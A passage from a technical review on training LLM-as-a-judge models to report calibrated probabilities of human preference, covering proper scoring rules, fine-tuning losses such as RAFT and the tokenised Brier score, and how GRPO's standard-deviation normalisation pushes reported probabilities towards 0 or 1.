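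The calibrated panel's advantage was greatest when labels were scarce. On RewardBench, the full panel reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the top five judges needed more than 300. But if the labels in that test were nearly constant, a few dozen would be enough to learn the constant, and the result would not be evidence of how the panel performs on ordinary preference data. DIAL can require as few as one pair if human preferences follow the judges' consensus. One pair identifies the strength of that preference only in principle, because estimating it would take many votes on the pair.

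What a correction learns also depends on the kind of label it is fitted to. Single votes at a given score average to *m*(*s*), so a correction fitted to them learns the share of people who prefer B. The calibrated panel learns from benchmark winners, and Dadkhahi and colleagues' translation tests use consensus labels, so both have the majority-label problem described earlier.

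## Which loss functions make the target probability the best report?

Training changes how the model processes the two responses, so it can separate pairs that a correction has to treat alike. Training minimises a loss or, equivalently, maximises a reward. It produces a probabilistic judge only if the best possible report on each pair under that loss or reward is the target *p*\*(*x*), and some natural rewards do not meet this condition.

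### Strictly proper scoring rules

A scoring rule *S*(*p*, *y*) gives a number to the report *p* once the outcome *y* is known. If higher numbers are better, the expected score of a report on a pair with target *p*\* is

$$\bar S(p;\,p^*) = p^*\,S(p,1) + (1-p^*)\,S(p,0).$$

The rule is strictly proper if, for every *p*\*, this expected score has its only maximum at *p* = *p*\*. If other reports can score as high as *p*\* but never higher, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) traces the idea from McCarthy's early formalisation (1956) through Savage (1971) to Gneiting and Raftery's general treatment (2007).

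The Brier score becomes a reward if one subtracts it from 1. On a pair with *p*\* = 0.7, the expected Brier reward is 0.79 − (*p* − 0.7)². The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the report gave to whatever happened:

$$S_{\log}(p,y) = y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

| Report | Expected Brier reward | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
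| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | −1.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | −∞ |

The Brier and log scores are both best at the target of 0.7, but they treat overconfidence differently. Reports of 0.5 and 0.9 earn the same expected Brier reward because they are equally far from the target, while the expected log score is clearly better for 0.5. Reporting 1.0 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected Brier reward by only 0.09. The expected log score for 1.0 is negative infinity, because 30 per cent of people prefer A and the report assigns zero probability to that preference.

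If a person prefers A, raising the reported probability of B from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the Brier loss from 0.81 to 0.98 and the log loss from 2.30 to 4.61. The Brier loss can't exceed 1, but the log loss has no upper limit.

The log score also penalises the same error more heavily on pairs where people nearly agree. A report that is 0.08 too low reduces the expected Brier reward by 0.0064 whatever the target. Under the log score, reporting 0.42 when the target is 0.50 reduces the expected reward by 0.013, but reporting 0.90 when the target is 0.98 reduces it by 0.051. The log score therefore suits a developer who cares whether 2 or 10 per cent of people object to a response.

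Savage's characterisation shows why these rules work and how to construct others. Take any strictly convex curve *G* and set

$$S(p,y) = G(p) + G'(p)\,(y-p).$$

The expected score is then *G*(*p*) + *G*′(*p*)(*p*\* − *p*), which is the height at *p*\* of the tangent to *G* at *p*. Because *G* is strictly convex, it lies above this tangent everywhere except at *p*. The expected score therefore can't exceed *G*(*p*\*), and only the report *p* = *p*\* reaches it. The Brier reward comes from *G*(*p*) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), and the log score from *G*(*p*) = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

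Rules with the same best report can still produce different models, because training adjusts parameters that affect all pairs at once and the rules weigh the remaining errors differently. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used five proper rules to train models to forecast real-world events. The model trained on the Brier score had the lowest Brier score, and the one trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest calibration error.

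Researchers sometimes use rewards that aren't proper. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives one example, the negative absolute difference between a model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. When the outcomes are single votes, the absolute difference has the flaw described earlier, in that the best report on a 70–30 pair is 1.0.

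### Cross-entropy on the verdict token

If the judge answers with one letter, training can act directly on the verdict-token probability. Write *q* for the model's probability of "B" and *z* = ℓ_B − ℓ_A for the difference between the two token scores, so that *q* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). Soft-label cross-entropy is the negative of the expected log score, with *q* as the report:

$$L = -p^*\ln q - (1-p^*)\ln(1-q).$$

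Its gradient with respect to *z* follows from the chain rule:

$$\frac{dL}{dq} = \frac{q-p^*}{q(1-q)}, \qquad \frac{dq}{dz} = q(1-q), \qquad \frac{dL}{dz} = q-p^*.$$

Training lowers *z* when *q* is above the target, raises *z* when *q* is below it, and has no net effect on *z* when the two are equal.

In practice *p*\* is unknown, but a single label *y* gives the gradient *q* − *y*, and its average over randomly drawn annotators is *q* − *p*\*. Suppose *q* is 0.9 and the target is 0.7. Then 70% of labels are "B", and each pushes *q* up with a gradient of −0.1. The other 30% are "A", and each pushes *q* down with a gradient of 0.9. The average gradient is 0.2, so *q* falls toward the target even though most labels push it up. Replacing the single label with the vote share of *m* annotators gives the same average gradient with 1/*m* of the variance.

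The Brier loss on *q* has the same optimum as cross-entropy, but its gradient, 2(*q* − *p*\*)*q*(1 − *q*), nearly vanishes when *q* is close to 0 or 1. If the model gives "B" a probability of 0.99 and the target is 0.3, the gradient is 0.69 for cross-entropy and 0.014 for the Brier loss. The larger gradient is useful here because untrained judges often start with extreme verdict-token probabilities.

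### Adding the majority label and perturbing the votes

Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), start from this loss and add two components. Their main term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's distribution to the vote share,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p\,\|\,q) = \hat p\ln\frac{\hat p}{q} + (1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q}.$$

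This differs from soft-label cross-entropy only by a quantity that depends on the votes and not on the model, so its gradient is again *q* − *p̂*. To stabilise training, they add ordinary cross-entropy on the majority label *r*, which is 0 or 1, and weight the two terms by α and 1 − α. For a choice between two responses, the combined gradient is

$$q - \left[\alpha\,\hat p + (1-\alpha)\,r\right].$$

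The best *q* is therefore a weighted average of the vote share and the majority label. With α = 0.8, the best *q* is 0.76 for a pair whose votes split 70 to 30, and 0.92 for one that splits 90 to 10. The combined loss thus no longer makes the vote share the best report. But Chen and colleagues found that α of about 0.8 matched human distributions best on all four of their datasets, so the added stability may be worth the bias. If each pair has only one vote, *p̂* and *r* are equal and the bias disappears.

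The other component addresses noise in the vote share. Before each update of the model, the program looks for a nearby label distribution on which the model does worse:

1. It starts from the observed vote share.
2. It changes the vote share by a small step in the direction that increases the divergence from the model's current output.
3. If the result is no longer a valid distribution, or lies more than a chosen distance from the observed one, the program moves it back to the nearest permitted point.
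4. After five such steps, it trains the model on the altered distribution.

The divergence grows as the labels move away from *q*, so the procedure widens the existing gap between them. With the paper's step size of 0.05, it lowers a vote share of 0.70 to about 0.65 when the model's probability is 0.76. This partly offsets the pull of the majority label. On the 70–30 pair, the calculated value at which training stops changing *q* is about 0.74, compared with 0.76 without the perturbation.

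None of this training teaches a judge to reason. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that any explanation their judge writes is for one sampled verdict, not the whole distribution.

### Supervised fine-tuning on written numbers

The alternative is to train the number that the judge writes. For pairs with several votes, Li and colleagues compose a target text that contains the vote share, optionally preceded by reasons, and minimise the usual loss for text,

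$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(\tau_t \mid x, \tau_1,\dots,\tau_{t-1}),$$

where τ₁ to τ_*T* are the tokens of the target text.

This loss does not account for numerical distance. If the label is "0.7", only the probability of the string "0.7" matters. Two judges might each give it a probability of 0.2, with one putting the remaining 0.8 on "0.6" and the other putting it on "0.1". Both have the same loss, −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) make the same point in *TRACT* about judges that grade from 1 to 5. When the correct grade is 1, putting probability on "5" raises the loss as much as putting the same probability on "2".

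Cross-entropy is still a strictly proper score, but for the distribution over strings. Its optimum is a model that writes each string as often as that string occurs as the label for such a pair. With ten votes and a target of 0.7, the vote shares occur with these probabilities:

| String | "0.5" | "0.6" | "0.7" | "0.8" | "0.9" | Any other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

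Sampling from this ideal model is equivalent to taking a new poll of ten people, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, returns "0.7" here, although the model gives that string a probability of only 0.27.

With fewer votes, greedy decoding returns the wrong probability. If three people vote on each pair and the target is 0.8, the most likely vote share is 1, with a probability of 0.51. With one vote per pair, the labels for a target of 0.7 are "1.0" in 70 per cent of cases and "0.0" in the rest, so a judge trained on them returns "1.0" under greedy decoding and behaves like a discrete judge, even though it writes a number.

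The model's probability of the string "1.0" is still 0.7, so the information is preserved. For any number of votes, the average of the strings' values, weighted by their probabilities, equals *p*\*, because the vote share is correct on average. Reading out this expected value therefore recovers the target even after training on single votes.

Having the judge write reasons before the number complicates this. To get reasons for the training texts, Li and colleagues gave Gemini-2.5-Flash the vote share and had it write an explanation that fits. The judge learns to imitate these explanations and to write numbers that follow from them. If the text for a vote share of 0.9 describes a clear advantage and the text for 0.6 a slight one, the number depends mostly on which explanation the judge writes. The expected value after a single explanation would then recover little of the average. The loss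 also counts every token equally, so a hundred tokens of explanation outweigh the few that make up the number.

### Losses that respect numerical distance

The simplest repair puts the expected value inside the loss. Regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), which Lukasik and colleagues proposed in 2025, computes the squared error of the model's average number:

$$L_{\text{RAFT}} = \Big(\sum_v v\,q(v) - y\Big)^2.$$

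Here *q*(*v*) is the model's probability of the number *v*. The label *y* was a grade in the original work. If *y* is a vote or a vote share instead, the expected loss is lowest when the average of *v* under *q* equals *p*\*, as with any squared error.

RAFT determines only the average of the model's output distribution. If the target is 0.7, a model that puts probability 0.7 on "1.0" and 0.3 on "0.0" has the right average, and so does a model that always writes "0.7". A developer who trains with RAFT and then decodes greedily could therefore get the majority label again.

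A loss from Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, closes this gap. The researchers wanted a model to state how likely its own answer was to be correct, but the loss needs only outcomes of 0 or 1, so a vote can take the place of correctness. The model chooses among the numbers 0 to *N*, usually with *N* = 100 so that each number is a percentage, and *q*ᵢ is its probability of writing *i*. The tokenised Brier score is the average Brier score over everything the model might write:

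$$L = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

Averaging over random votes gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(\frac{i}{N}-p^*\right)^2 + p^*(1-p^*).$$

The sum is a weighted average of squared distances from the target, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the nearest available number. Li, Wu and colleagues state this as a theorem and call such a loss a proper scoring rule for verbalised confidence. The optimum is unique unless the target is halfway between the two nearest available numbers, when any mixture of the two does equally well.

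The weighted average also splits into the squared error of the mean and the variance of the written number. The tokenised Brier score is thus the RAFT loss, averaged over votes, plus a charge for variance. Three models that all have the right average on a 70–30 pair illustrate the difference:

| Model writes | Excess RAFT loss | Excess tokenised Brier score | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0.7" always | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
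| "0.6" or "0.8", equally often | 0 | 0.01 | 0.6 or 0.8 |
| "1.0" in 70% of runs, "0.0" in 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 1.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning on single votes leads to the model in the last row, which the tokenised Brier score charges most.

A loss can account for the distance between grades without making a single number the best report. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) describes a reward that includes the ranked probability score, a proper rule for ordered grades that penalises probability more the further it is from the label. The score adds up the squared differences between the predicted and target cumulative probabilities, where a level's cumulative probability is the probability of that level or any below it. On a scale of tenths, with "0.7" as the label, putting all the probability on "0.6" gives a loss of 1, and putting it all on "0.1" gives a loss of 6. But because the rule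 is proper for the whole distribution, the best report for ten votes is still the full spread of vote shares in the earlier table.

Chiang and colleagues extend RAFT to judges that write reasons before grading. Their loss adds the squared error of the average grade to ordinary cross-entropy on the reasons and the grade. These terms don't conflict at the optimum, because a model that reproduces the distribution of labels also has the right average.

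They train the judge in two stages because, in use, it must grade from reasons it wrote itself rather than from another model's. In the first stage, they train it on reasons written by GPT-4. The resulting model then writes its own reasons and grades for every training example, and the researchers replace its grades with the original ones. In the second stage, they train a fresh copy of the starting model on these texts. Without the second stage, the average correlation with the reference grades was 0.094 lower. The judge still learns its reasons by imitation, and no part of the loss favours reasons that lead to more accurate grades.

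### Rewards for a single vote

Reinforcement learning can favour such reasons, because the judge writes its own text and the reward depends on where that text ends up. The obvious reward is 1 when the judge's verdict agrees with the label and 0 otherwise. This is how developers usually train models on questions with a correct answer, but it doesn't produce probabilities. If the judge says "B" with probability *q* on a 70–30 pair, its expected reward is

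$$0.7\,q + 0.3\,(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4\,q,$$

which is highest at *q* = 1. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a model for typed decisions, repairs this reward by subtracting the probability that the model gave to its sampled answer. At *q* = 0.9, the verdict "B" then earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average and "A" earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so training shifts probability towards "A". At *q* = 0.7 both earn zero. On average, the resulting gradient is proportional to that of the Brier score.

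Li and colleagues reward the written number instead. The program that extracts it from the judge's output τ, called a parser, returns the number *p* if it finds one between 0 and 1, and otherwise marks the output as unparsable, written ⊥. The Brier reward for a single label *y* is

$$R_{\text{Brier}}(\tau;y) = \begin{cases} 1-(p-y)^2 & \text{if the parser returns } p,\\ 0 & \text{if it returns } \bot. \end{cases}$$

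The log reward first clips the number, so that anything below 0.001 counts as 0.001 and anything above 0.999 counts as 0.999. With *p*′ for the clipped number and ε = 0.001,

$$R_{\text{Log}}(\tau;y) = \begin{cases} y\ln p' + (1-y)\ln(1-p') & \text{if the parser returns } p,\\ \ln \varepsilon & \text{if it returns } \bot. \end{cases}$$

Clipping keeps the log reward finite, with a minimum of ln 0.001, or about −6.9. A judge that writes a probability of 0.7 for "B" earns a Brier reward of 0.91 if the label is "B" and 0.51 if it is "A". The corresponding log rewards are −0.36 and −1.20. In both schemes, an unparsable output earns the same reward as the worst possible number. Li and colleagues report that this was enough to drive the share of parsable outputs towards 1.

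### Why the target earns the highest expected reward

Li and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that any judge that maximises the expected reward over the whole population of pairs and annotators always writes a parsable number, writes the same number each time it sees the same pair, and writes the target probability. Under the log reward, the number equals the target after clipping. The proof assumes that the judge can produce any number for each pair, independently of its numbers for other pairs.

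We first consider the Brier reward for a single pair with target *p*\*. Let *s* be the probability that the output is parsable, and let *P* be the number in a parsable output, which may vary from run to run.

**Step 1.** Average over the label. The annotator's vote doesn't depend on what the judge happens to write, so a given number *P* earns, on average,

$$1-(P-p^*)^2-p^*(1-p^*).$$

**Step 2.** Average over the judge's runs. The expected squared distance splits into a systematic error and a variance:

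$$\mathbb{E}\left[(P-p^*)^2\right] = (\mathbb{E}[P]-p^*)^2+\mathrm{Var}(P).$$

**Step 3.** Include unparsable outputs. They earn zero, so the expected reward on the pair is

$$s\left[\,1-p^*(1-p^*)-(\mathbb{E}[P]-p^*)^2-\mathrm{Var}(P)\,\right].$$

**Step 4.** The bracket is largest when the variance is zero and the average number equals *p*\*. Its value is then 1 − *p*\*(1 − *p*\*), which is at least 0.75. Because this is positive, any *s* below 1 reduces the reward.

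**Step 5.** By assumption, the judge can reach the maximum on all pairs at the same time. A judge that maximises the average must therefore reach the maximum on every pair, except on a set of pairs with probability zero.

Random variation in a judge's reports therefore lowers its expected reward even if the reports average to the right number, as in the earlier example of a judge that alternates between 0.6 and 0.8. The same holds for other strictly proper rules, because any number other than *p*\* has a lower expected score than *p*\*, and so does any mixture that includes such a number.

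For the log reward, the expected score of a clipped number *p*′ is

$$\phi(p') = p^*\ln p' + (1-p^*)\ln(1-p').$$

This function is strictly concave, and its derivative, *p*\*/*p*′ − (1 − *p*\*)/(1 − *p*′), is zero only at *p*′ = *p*\*. If the target lies outside the range from 0.001 to 0.999, the best clipped number is the nearer end of the range. The expected score there is still above ln 0.001, so unparsable outputs again lose reward. Such targets are a small exception to the claim that all variation lowers the reward. If the target is 0.9995, for example, the judge can vary its number between 0.999 and 1 without losing reward, because the program counts all those numbers as 0.999.

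In *ALPHABET*, a paper on training models to forecast events, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse a log score with a floor of 0.001 on the probability given to the actual outcome but no ceiling. A report of 1 then gets the maximum score of zero when the outcome is B and loses only 6.9 when it is A. They show that this rule isn't proper, because overstating a near-certainty can improve the expected score. By the same calculation, a judge should report 1 whenever the target exceeds about 0.997. Li and colleagues' clipping avoids this problem because a report of 1 scores the same as 0.999 whatever the outcome, and the Brier score needs no clipping.

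### What the proof assumes

A real judge may be unable to report *p*\* on every pair, because its parameters are shared between all pairs and it may not detect the features that divide people. It has to give the same number to all pairs it cannot distinguish. Under any strictly proper rule, the best such number is the average of their targets, because the expected score is linear in the target. The same was true of the best correction of a single score.

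The proposition also concerns expectations over the population, while training uses a finite sample. Li and colleagues' reinforcement learning uses one label per pair. A judge that memorised those labels and reported 0 or 1 for each pair would earn the highest possible reward on the sample but be useless on new pairs. The averages in the proof arise only if the judge treats similar pairs alike, so that differing votes on them pull its reported probability away from 0 and 1. Li and colleagues train on these data for only one pass, which leaves little opportunity for memorisation. Memorisation is also a risk with cross-entropy and the tokenised Brier score when each pair has one vote.

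Finally, the proposition covers only the maximum of the reward, not how training approaches it. Li and colleagues optimise with GRPO, whose normalisation step can distort what the judge learns.

### Training the reasons and the number separately

The written-number reward treats the reasons and the number as one sequence. If a good chain of thought leads to a distribution centred on 0.7 but the model happens to write 0.4, the reasons share the blame. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, avoid this by combining reinforcement learning with RAFT. The judge writes a chain of thought *c*, and the program then computes the average number *ŷ*(*x*, *c*) from the token probabilities instead of sampling one. The reward is

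$$r(c) = -\left(\hat y(x,c)-y\right)^2+\lambda\ln P(y\mid x,c),$$

where the term with λ is ordinary log-likelihood for the label. Since this reward depends on the model's own parameters, the gradient of its expected value has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\,r(c)\,\nabla\ln P(c\mid x)+\nabla r(c)\,\right].$$

The term with ∇ ln *P*(*c* | *x*) makes chains of thought more probable if they lead to good predictions. To reduce noise, Zhang, Chen and colleagues sample several chains for each input and compare each chain's reward with the average reward of the others. The term ∇*r*(*c*) improves the predicted number directly, as in supervised training, so the model doesn't have to sample a better one first.

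The method was built for grades of single responses. With votes as labels, the expected squared error would be

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[(\hat y(x,c)-p^*)^2\right]+p^*(1-p^*),$$

so the optimum requires the average number to equal *p*\* after every chain of thought. A judge whose number depends on which response it happens to argue for would pay for that variation. However, the variation between numbers after one fixed chain costs nothing, so the developer should read out the expected value, as with RAFT.

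Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove that the predictor with the lowest squared error has the highest possible Pearson correlation with the labels. The converse is false, because a judge that reports 0.45 + 0.1*p*\* has the same correlation as one that reports *p*\*, but its reports all lie between 0.45 and 0.55. Correlation is therefore a poor substitute for a proper score when the reported probabilities have to be accurate.

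The table compares the losses for a judge that chooses between two responses. "Imitation" means the model copies reasons from its training texts, and "reward" means training favours reasons that lead to better numbers.

| Loss or reward | Labels per pair | Optimum | Training of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the verdict token | One or more | Verdict-token probability equals *p*\* | None |
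| KL divergence plus majority label | Several | Between the vote share and the majority label | None |
| Fine-tuning on the written vote share | Several; about ten for greedy decoding | The distribution of vote shares | Imitation, if the texts include reasons |
| Squared error of the average number (RAFT) | One or more | Average number equals *p*\* | None; imitation in *TRACT* |
| Tokenised Brier score | One or more | Always the available number nearest to *p*\* | None |
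| Brier reward on the written number | One or more | Always *p*\* | Reward |
| Clipped log reward on the written number | One or more | Always *p*\*, up to clipping at 0.001 and 0.999 | Reward |
| Squared error after sampled reasons (*REAL*) | One or more | Average number equals *p*\* after any reasons | Reward |

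## Does reinforcement learning reach the probability that the loss rewards?

The Brier and log rewards are highest, on average, when a judge reports the target probability. Whether training reaches the target also depends on the algorithm that uses the rewards to update the model. Li and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics. The way standard GRPO rescales rewards pushes the judge's reports past the target, towards 0 or 1. Omitting one division from the rescaling prevents this.

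### How GRPO updates a judge

For each pair, GRPO goes through these steps:

1. The judge writes *n* separate outputs, each with its own reasons and number.
2. A program scores all *n* outputs against the same label.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, plus a tiny constant δ that prevents division by zero.

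The result is called the advantage of the output. If *R*ᵢ is the reward of output *i*, *R̄* the group's mean and σ̂ its standard deviation, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\hat\sigma+\delta}.$$

Training makes outputs with positive advantages more probable and outputs with negative advantages less probable. It does this by moving the judge's parameters in the direction of the average of *A*ᵢ∇ ln π(τᵢ | *x*), where π(τᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the judge writes output τᵢ for the pair *x*. Li and colleagues sample 32 outputs per pair.

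GRPO only compares outputs within a group, so a group in which every output contains the same number gives no training signal. If a judge always writes 0.95 on a pair where preferences split 70 to 30, all the advantages are zero whichever label the pair has. Only training on other pairs can change the probability the judge writes for this one.

### Subtracting the mean is harmless

The group's mean includes the reward of output *i* itself, so

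$$R_i-\bar R = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)R_i-\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

For a given label, the rewards of the other outputs don't depend on output *i*, so subtracting them shifts the score of every possible output *i* by the same amount on average. This doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1 and can't all rise together. The expected gradient is therefore the gradient of the expected reward, multiplied by 1 − 1/*n*. For groups of 32 this factor is 0.97, which only makes the training steps slightly smaller.

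*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) derives this result for outcomes of 0 or 1, and Ye and colleagues prove it for any number of possible outcomes.

### Dividing by the standard deviation is not

Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer B, and a group of four outputs contains the reports 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The table gives each report's advantage under the Brier reward, before and after the division. The averages weight the two labels by 0.7 and 0.3.

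| Report | Before, label B | Before, label A | Before, average | After, label B | After, label A | After, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.065 | 0.135 | −0.005 | −1.52 | 1.36 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 (each) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.055 | −0.145 | −0.005 | 1.29 | −1.46 | 0.46 |

Before the division, the correct report of 0.7 has the highest average advantage. After it, 0.8 does.

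The rewards in this group have a standard deviation of 0.043 when the label is B and 0.099 when it is A. They vary more under label A because the reports are far from 0, and the squared error grows faster at that distance. This larger variation lets the 30 per cent who prefer A balance the 70 per cent who prefer B. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in variation, so the majority gets too much weight.

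Ye and colleagues work out what the judge is then learning to report. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the reward across the judge's possible reports when the label is B, and σ₀ the same when the label is A. In large groups, the expected update is the one that the same scoring rule would produce if the target were

$$\tilde p = \frac{p^*/(\sigma_1+\delta)}{p^*/(\sigma_1+\delta)+(1-p^*)/(\sigma_0+\delta)}.$$

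The effective target *p̃* is the probability of each outcome divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome, with the results rescaled to add up to 1. Their theorem covers any number of outcomes. The effective target equals the true one only if the spreads are all equal. For the four reports above, *p̃* is 0.84.

Bereket and Leskovec had used an approximation to find the same weights for two outcomes. In both versions, the effective target depends on the judge's current reports, so it changes during training.

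### Where the drift leads

Neither paper gives a formula for reports that cluster around a single number *p*, as they should late in training, but a short calculation supplies one. In Savage's form, a proper score is *G*(*p*) + *G*′(*p*)(*y* − *p*), and its slope with respect to the report is *G*″(*p*)(*y* − *p*). If the reports have a small standard deviation *s*, the rewards therefore have standard deviations of about

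$$\sigma_1 \approx G''(p)\,(1-p)\,s, \qquad \sigma_0 \approx G''(p)\,p\,s.$$

The factors *G*″(*p*) and *s* cancel in the effective target, which leaves

$$\tilde p = \frac{p^*p}{p^*p+(1-p^*)(1-p)}.$$

The curve *G* no longer appears, so the result is the same for the Brier score, the log score and every other smooth proper score with *G*″(*p*) > 0.

In terms of odds, the effective target is the true target multiplied by the current report. For a pair with *p*\* = 0.7, a judge that correctly reports 0.7 has an effective target of 0.845. If its reports move there, the effective target becomes 0.927, then 0.967, and so on towards 1. When most people prefer A, the same process leads to 0.

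Some other cases show how the speed of the drift depends on the size of the majority. These are successive values of the formula and not steps of training:

| True target and starting report | Effective target | After moving there | After moving again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.927 | 0.967 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.999 | more than 0.999 |

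In the first row, where *p*\* = 0.5, the effective target equals the judge's current report, whatever that report is. If a judge reports 0.8 on an evenly divided pair, training on that pair therefore doesn't push it towards 0.5.

The advantages show why training favours the majority. When a group's reports are clustered, a report *d* above their average has an expected advantage of about (2*p*\* − 1)*d*/*s*. A vote for B raises the advantage of a higher report by as much as a vote for A lowers it, however surprising the vote was. Training on absolute error favours the majority in the same way.

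The calculation assumes large groups, closely clustered reports and a negligible δ. The last assumption usually holds. If reports vary by 0.01 around 0.7, the Brier rewards for the two labels have standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.014, far larger than the δ of 0.000001 that Ye and colleagues use. A δ of 0.1 would lower the effective target from 0.845 to about 0.715, because it would be much larger than both standard deviations and make the divisor almost the same for either label.

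How tightly a judge's reports cluster matters more. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two standard deviations are equal by symmetry and the effective target is correct, but the target becomes distorted as the reports narrow. Bereket and Leskovec simulated this for a true probability of 0.7 and the log reward. With evenly spread reports, the divided advantages were close to the true ones. With reports concentrated around 0.7, they were too large for higher reported numbers, and with reports concentrated near 1, the error was even larger. They describe this as a feedback loop.

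Small groups have the same problem. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, in a group of two the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. A vote for B then favours the higher of the two reports by a fixed amount, and a vote for A favours the lower by the same amount. If 70 per cent of votes are for B, the higher report is favoured on average, whatever the two reports are.

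On the mathematics problems on which GRPO became popular, the division can't change the balance between labels, because each problem has one correct answer and so its label never varies. The division still gives some problems more weight than others. Bereket and Leskovec note that the developers of Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, had already removed the division for that reason.

### What happens to trained models

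Bereket and Leskovec first tested GRPO in a setting with known probabilities. They generated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with a single answer of 0 or 1, and drew each category's probability of a 1 at random between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they used a table of parameters that determined how often it output each number from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. The reward was the log score.

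They then trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on results from a biological experiment. Given a gene and a pattern of gene activity, the model had to write the percentage chance that suppressing the gene would strongly affect the pattern. They tested it on genes whose suppression was not covered in the training data.

In both settings they compared GRPO, with and without division by the group's standard deviation, to two other algorithms that don't divide by it. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the other outputs in the group, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) subtracts the prediction of a separately trained model.

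| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | Accuracy, artificial data | ECE, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

On the artificial data, predicted probabilities under standard GRPO ended at 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and at 0.01 for every category below it. The size of the ECE is consistent with this, since probabilities drawn evenly between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, which is 0.24 below 0.99.

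Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because reports of 0.99 and 0.7 lead to the same verdict. But AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher prediction than a random negative one, fell from 0.82 to 0.75. Standard GRPO had erased the differences between categories on the same side of 0.5.

GRPO also clips its updates, which limits how far one batch of outputs can change the model. Bereket and Leskovec checked whether this contributed to the overconfidence by training with different clipping thresholds and with no clipping, and the results barely changed.

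The gene experiment shows how standard GRPO behaves after long training. The researchers evaluated it in the fifteenth pass over the data, when the other three algorithms had their best validation rewards, although its own validation reward had started falling much earlier. A developer who monitored a proper score on held-out data would have stopped sooner and obtained a less overconfident model.

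They trained only on the log reward, but they also computed the advantages for the Brier reward and found the same pattern. They conjectured that it holds for strictly proper scores in general. The formula for clustered reports supports the conjecture late in training, but it doesn't cover widely spread reports.

### The same comparison in event forecasting

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to forecast events from a prediction market. The model searched news articles and then gave a probability for each possible outcome. They trained it with the Brier reward and with the log reward, each with and without the division, in groups of 16. After 39 training steps, the four versions made 3,188 forecasts each:

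| Reward | Division | Brier score | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 13 |

This Brier score adds up the squared errors over all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. On the same benchmark, the untrained model scored 0.731, and giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771. Training with the division therefore made the model worse, leaving it about as good as a uniform guess.

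Part of the gap under the Brier reward comes from invalid forecasts, which receive the worst possible score of 2. Excluding them from both averages reduces the gap from 0.09 to about 0.04. The comparison under the log reward is cleaner because its two versions had almost equal numbers of invalid forecasts and still differed by 0.09.

When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both versions, the version without the division was significantly better under either reward, while accuracy did not differ significantly. The division mostly worsened the reliability part of the Brier score and did little damage to resolution. Models trained with it were too confident, but they distinguished likely outcomes from unlikely ones about as well as models trained without it. The significance tests cover variation between forecasting questions, not between training runs, so they don't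 show how much the results would differ if training were repeated.

The experiment also departs from the theorem because each output in a group followed its own searches, whereas the theorem holds the evidence fixed. With more than two outcomes, the division doesn't always cause overconfidence. Ye and colleagues prove that it sharpens the distribution if more likely outcomes have smaller reward spreads, but in other cases it can flatten the distribution or move probability between outcomes. Even with two outcomes, a judge that starts on the wrong side of 0.5 can have too low an effective target at first. If it reports 0.2 when the target is 0.7, its effective target is 0.37. The effective target rises with its reports and eventually passes 0.7.

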